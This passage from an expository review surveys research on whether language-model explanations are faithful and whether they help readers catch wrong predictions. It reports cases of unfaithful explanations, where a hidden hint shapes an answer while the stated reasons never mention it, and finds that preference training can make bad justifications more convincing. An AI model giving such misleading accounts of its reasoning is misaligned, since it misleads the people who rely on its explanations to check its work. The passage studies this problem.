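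An explanation can also mention a word without saying that it changed the prediction. In Atanasova and colleagues' test, one explanation that failed was "A man is not a tall person", written after the word "blue" had changed the label. The revision "A man is not a tall person in a blue suit" would pass, but it still gives height as the reason, so a reader would not learn that the colour had changed the prediction.

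Siegel and colleagues' correlation tests could show whether the revised explanations single out influential words or just mention more words. Wang and Atanasova used only the original insertion test, which they acknowledge covers one kind of faithfulness.

Some of the improvement may well be real, because attention weights carry information from inside the model that made the prediction. Most explanations are based on less than that, though attention weights are an uncertain guide to importance. The results show that the revised explanations omit fewer influential words, but not yet that the reasons they give are truer.

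### Why a pipeline does not settle the matter

If the second model in a pipeline sees the explanation but not the input, only the explanation can directly affect the label. But a hidden reason can still influence the first model when it writes the explanation.

Zaman and Srivastava measured how much of a hint's influence takes this route. They used causal mediation analysis, a method for splitting an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that does not. Let *x* be the question, *x*ₕ the same question with the hint, *e* and *e*ₕ the explanations that the model writes for each, and *p* the probability of the hinted answer. Then, averaged over questions,

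direct effect = p(xₕ, e) − p(x, e),

indirect effect = p(x, eₕ) − p(x, e).

The direct effect shows what happens if the model is given the hint but keeps its old explanation. The indirect effect shows what happens if the hint is removed but the explanation it influenced stays. The analysis included only explanations that did not acknowledge the hint.

With the professor's hint, the indirect effect differed reliably from zero for all three small models on all three datasets. So the hint can influence the answer through an explanation that never mentions the professor. Part of this effect may be label leakage, since the models sometimes stated their answer within the explanation. Generally, the direct effect was larger than the indirect effect with the metadata tag, but smaller with the black squares.

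When a pipeline withholds the input (*x* or *x*ₕ) from the second model, the direct effect is zero, but the indirect effect can be just as large. The first model uses the hint to generate a sensible argument for the suggested answer, and the second model predicts that answer from the argument. The explanation causes the label, but it omits the hint, which is the real reason for both.

The same can happen without a planted hint. Suppose the first model relies on word overlap and receives the pair about the judge and the actor. It generates the explanation that being paid by someone means that person paid, and the second model predicts entailment from it. The label and the explanation are both correct, but neither shows that the first model only compared words.

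To find out why the explanation supports one label and not another, researchers would have to repeat the experiments on the model that writes it.

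## Does an explanation help a reader catch a wrong prediction?

Researchers can edit the input and rerun the classifier, but someone reading a single explanation usually has only the input, the label and the explanation. The explanation can help them catch an error only if explanations of wrong predictions tend to look different from explanations of right ones.

How useful a difference in explanation quality is depends on how often the model is wrong. In an invented example, a classifier with 85% accuracy makes 1,000 predictions, and a reader judges the explanation to be bad for 60% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones.

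| | Predictions | Explanation looks bad | Explanation looks good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 150 | 90 | 60 |
| Right | 850 | 170 | 680 |
| All | 1,000 | 260 | 740 |

The check catches 60% of the errors, but 170 of its 260 alarms, about two thirds, are false. If *r* is the share of predictions that are wrong, *t* the share of wrong predictions with a bad explanation, and *f* the share of right predictions with one, then

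share of alarms that are real errors = r·t / (r·t + (1 − r)·f).

When *t* equals *f*, this is *r*, so the reader would do as well rechecking predictions at random. In the example, the check may still be worthwhile, because the reader rechecks 26% of the predictions and the error rate among the rest is about 8% instead of 15%.

How often an implausible explanation accompanies a wrong prediction varies by task. In the human ratings for *ZARA*, this happened far more often on ECQA than on e-SNLI.

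### Checking an explanation against the text

Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, tested whether bad explanations reveal wrong answers. They prompted four language models with examples that included explanations, drawn from e-SNLI, a hard version of the question-answering dataset HotpotQA, and a synthetic dataset they created. In the synthetic dataset, a model might be given a text stating that Danielle is a student and Mary hangs out with Danielle, then asked who hangs out with a student.

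For three of the models, explanations raised accuracy by at most 5.4 points and sometimes lowered it. InstructGPT's accuracy on e-SNLI fell from 56.8% to 41.8% when it generated an explanation before its prediction. Only the newest model, text-davinci-002, improved on all three datasets, by 4.7 to 14.9 points when the explanation came first.

Ye and Durrett then judged whether each explanation was factual, meaning it agreed with the text, and whether it was consistent, meaning it supported the model's answer. The table shows how often InstructGPT's explanations were non-factual, calculated from the published rates for 250 questions per dataset.

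| Dataset | Order | Wrong answers with a non-factual explanation | Right answers with a non-factual explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Label-first | 104 of 113 | 17 of 137 |
| Synthetic | Explanation-first | about 44 of 104 | about 24 of 146 |
| HotpotQA | Label-first | 68 of 115 | 9 of 135 |
| HotpotQA | Explanation-first | 48 of 95 | 3 of 155 |

These results are much better than the invented ones. With explanation-first answers on HotpotQA, for example, the check catches half of the errors, and only three of its 51 alarms are false. But the researchers chose HotpotQA questions so that InstructGPT would get many wrong, which keeps the share of false alarms low. They also judged those explanations by hand.

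Consistency was far less useful on e-SNLI. All but three of InstructGPT's 250 explanations supported its label, so checking consistency could catch at most three of its 95 errors. Ye and Durrett did not rate factuality there, because the explanations often rely on common knowledge that the two sentences don't contain.

On the synthetic dataset, a program can check whether an explanation is factual by looking for each of its sentences in the text. The researchers had the program go through InstructGPT's five most likely answers and accept the first with a factual explanation, which raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%.

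For e-SNLI they used a cruder score, *v*, the share of the explanation's words that also occur in the premise. They added it to the model's label probabilities, *p*, and trained a small calibrator to correct them:

p̂ = softmax(W[p; v] + b),

where *W* and *b* are learned weights and softmax turns the results into probabilities. With 128 labelled examples, correcting the probabilities without *v* raised accuracy from 59.4% to 65.4%, and including *v* raised it to 68.5%. With only 32 examples, *v* made no difference.

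Some of the three extra points may come from the calibrator using *v* to choose labels rather than to spot bad explanations. It can weight *v* differently for each label, so it could learn, for instance, that an explanation with few words from the premise often belongs to a neutral pair, whether or not the explanation is sound.

### Words that favour another label

Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, looked for differences with the help of a much simpler classifier. DeepSeek-R1 labelled and explained 25,000 film reviews from IMDB, 7,458 news items from AG News and 70,000 short descriptions from WikiOntology. Patil also trained linear classifiers, which give each word or two-word phrase a weight for each label. The contribution of a feature *f* in a text *x* is

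TFIDF(f, x) · β(c, f),

where TFIDF is high for words that are frequent in this text but rare in others, β is the learned weight, and *c* is the label that the linear classifier predicts. Features with a positive contribution support that label, and those with a negative one contradict it. Patil took up to five of the strongest on each side and counted how many appeared in DeepSeek-R1's explanation. These are the average shares with logistic regression as the linear classifier:

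| Dataset | DeepSeek-R1's accuracy | Supporting: right predictions | Supporting: wrong predictions | Contradicting: right predictions | Contradicting: wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiOntology | 96.9% | 51.5% | 30.2% | 12.0% | 21.1% |
| AG News | 84.7% | 53.4% | 47.2% | 15.4% | 24.7% |
| IMDB | 96.5% | 27.7% | 21.2% | 13.0% | 19.8% |

Explanations of wrong predictions mentioned fewer supporting words and more contradicting ones on all three datasets. The same was true with another kind of linear classifier and with three or seven features instead of five.

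Part of this pattern may reflect disagreement between the two models. Suppose DeepSeek-R1 wrongly labels a news item "business" and the linear classifier correctly labels it "sports". Words that suggest business then count as contradicting, and an explanation for "business" will naturally mention them. Comparing the two labels would reveal the disagreement without any explanation. Patil would have to test whether the explanations help more than comparing the labels does.

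A difference in average scores is also not enough to identify which predictions are wrong. Even if some threshold on these scores caught 60% of the errors on IMDB and flagged only 20% of the correct predictions, it would find 525 errors and raise 4,825 false alarms, because so few predictions are wrong. Patil notes that the scores measure agreement with an outside model's evidence, not faithfulness.

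### When people read the explanations

In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers answer questions before and after reading an explanation by GPT-3 or one of two T5 models. Five people answered each question, and the majority answer counted. Explanations turned a wrong answer into a right one for 17.8% of StrategyQA questions and 15.3% of OpenBookQA questions. After reading, the majority was still or newly wrong on 35.0% of StrategyQA questions and 54.9% of OpenBookQA questions. The researchers say that many of the explanations for these questions misled people, but people had already got some of the questions wrong before reading.

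Whether an explanation helped people was almost unrelated to whether the model's prediction was right. Even a false explanation could help. When asked whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance, GPT-3 gave an explanation that dated the movement to the late 1600s, more than two centuries too early, but it still led people to the correct answer, "yes".

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports a larger study, with 1,626 participants, in which the AI was about as accurate as the people it advised. On beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone, 89% accurate when they saw the AI's label and confidence, and 88% accurate when the AI also explained its label. Adding explanations to the label and confidence didn't significantly improve accuracy on book reviews or law-school admission (LSAT) questions either. When the AI was wrong, explaining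 its chosen answer made people less accurate on beer reviews and LSAT questions, but more accurate on book reviews.

Only the LSAT explanations were free text; the reviews had highlights. One researcher, rather than a model, produced the LSAT explanations by condensing a prep book's explanations of the right answers and writing arguments for the wrong ones in the same concise style. Explanations of right and wrong answers were therefore designed to look alike, so the results show what happens when readers have no visible difference between them to help catch errors.

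*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) used explanations written by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). Eighty crowdworkers, 16 in each condition, judged whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims to fool readers. ChatGPT read ten Wikipedia passages about each claim before giving a verdict and an explanation. The table gives the workers' accuracy, split by whether ChatGPT's verdict was right.

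| What people saw with the claim | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall, people judged 74% of claims correctly with explanations and 73% with passages, but explanations took them one minute per claim instead of two and a half. Readers of explanations rejected only 35% of ChatGPT's wrong verdicts, and they also rejected 13% of its right ones. ChatGPT judged 78% of the claims correctly, so a reader who accepted every verdict would have been more accurate than the average reader.

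Readers who caught a wrong verdict most often did so by noticing that the explanation contradicted itself. One claim was that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called it false, then explained that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. This kind of error is easy to see, and better models probably make it less often.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

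In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates DeepSeek-R1's answers to university entrance problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Half of the answers were wrong. Each condition had 25 participants. Most participants could not solve the problems themselves.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
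|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues found that an argument for the answer raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points and of wrong ones by 3.8, while a reasoning trace did not raise acceptance of wrong answers. These figures only partly support their conclusion that one-sided explanations and reasoning traces raise acceptance whether or not the answer is right. Arguments on both sides were best at exposing errors, as Si and colleagues had also found. But each percentage is based on about 100 judgments, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

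In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones and did not improve average accuracy. By contrast, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a benefit on LSAT questions. With a model's explanations, people agreed with 89.2% of its correct predictions and recovered from 47.5% of its wrong ones, compared with 62.5% and 27.5% when they saw only the prediction.

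One possible reason for this success is that an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to judge an argument, whereas a reader checking a claim about Joe Torre's career as a baseball manager may not know the facts. The LSAT explanations in Bansal and colleagues' study came from a person trying to make wrong answers sound right, while a model's explanations may have more visible gaps. Even so, people failed to correct more than half of the wrong predictions.

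Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, turned this section's basic condition into a score. They sort answers into four groups, by whether the answer is right and whether a rater judged it correctly without a justification. Then they measure how often a rater who reads the justification judges each group correctly, and average the four results:

v_bal = ¼ · (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP).

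FP stands for wrong answers the rater accepted, TN for wrong answers rejected, FN for right answers rejected and TP for right answers accepted. A rater who accepts everything gets 1 on two groups and 0 on the others, and so scores 0.5 however accurate the model is.

Across seven models and five datasets, with language models as raters, the more accurate models tended to score lower, mainly because raters missed more of those models' wrong answers. Preference training, which teaches a model to write responses that judges prefer, can have the same effect. Before this training, justifications from the open model Tulu helped raters catch 71.7% of the wrong arithmetic answers that had fooled them without justifications. After it, the figure was 60.2%. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the training makes bad justifications more fluent. Another possibility is that a better model's remaining errors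 occur on harder questions, where any flaw is difficult to spot.

They also tested 19 students on competition mathematics. The students correctly judged 83.6% of answers without a justification and 80.9% with one, a difference of about four judgments. These students could check many answers themselves, so the justifications had little room to help.

### Evidence from outside the explanation

Adding information to justifications helped Zhu and colleagues' raters more consistently than rewriting them in a clearer or more formal style. When a stronger model checked each factual claim and marked the doubtful ones, v_bal rose for all three models tested, by 0.026 to 0.086. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), explanations that cited evidence from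 the question were more likely to accompany correct answers, and quiz players were also more likely to choose them.

An explanation can help readers catch a wrong prediction only if they look at the evidence. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people who examined long reasoning traces felt overloaded and checked steps with web searches or their own knowledge. But an explanation can draw attention away from the evidence. In an eye-tracking experiment in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants who received explanations looked more at them and less at the schedule they were judging, although they did not accept significantly more advice.

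### Checking the answer and checking the reason

All of these experiments test whether people or programs can tell that an answer is wrong. Checking whether the model had a good reason for its answer is a different task, but the two are easy to confuse because both begin with reading the explanation and asking whether it makes sense.

An unfaithful explanation can still help a reader check an answer if it makes a claim the reader can judge, such as that race tracks are not usually in yards. InstructGPT's label-first explanations had no influence on its answers, yet non-factual ones exposed 104 of its 113 errors on the synthetic dataset. This is probably because no pair of true facts in that dataset supported a wrong answer, so the model had to invent a pair that did. A faithful explanation can also fail to expose an error. For example, if a model rejects a true claim on the false premise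 that Neptune has ten moons, and its explanation states that premise, the explanation is faithful, but a reader who does not know the real number may accept the wrong verdict.

Readers do need a faithful explanation to check why a classifier made its prediction. Imagine two classifiers that read a film review ending "The acting was terrible. 2/10." One relies on the comment about acting and the other only on the score. Both predict "negative" and explain that the acting was terrible. The reader sees the same review, label and explanation in both cases, so cannot tell from them which classifier relied on the comment. Changing the score to 9/10 and running both classifiers again could reveal the difference.

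Flawed reasoning in an explanation does not prove that the answer is wrong. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), which tested models on grade-school mathematics, 31.6% of correct answers to the hardest problems came with invalid working, so a reader who rejected such answers would have lost nearly a third of the correct ones. The paper also cautions that invalid working does not prove that the model did no useful reasoning internally.

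A moderator who reads every flagged post can use an explanation to check the classifier's label, even if the explanation doesn't describe how the classifier chose it. But someone deciding whether to let the classifier remove a million unread posts needs to know whether its reasons will hold up on those posts. Even many convincing explanations of correct labels can't show this unless they are faithful.
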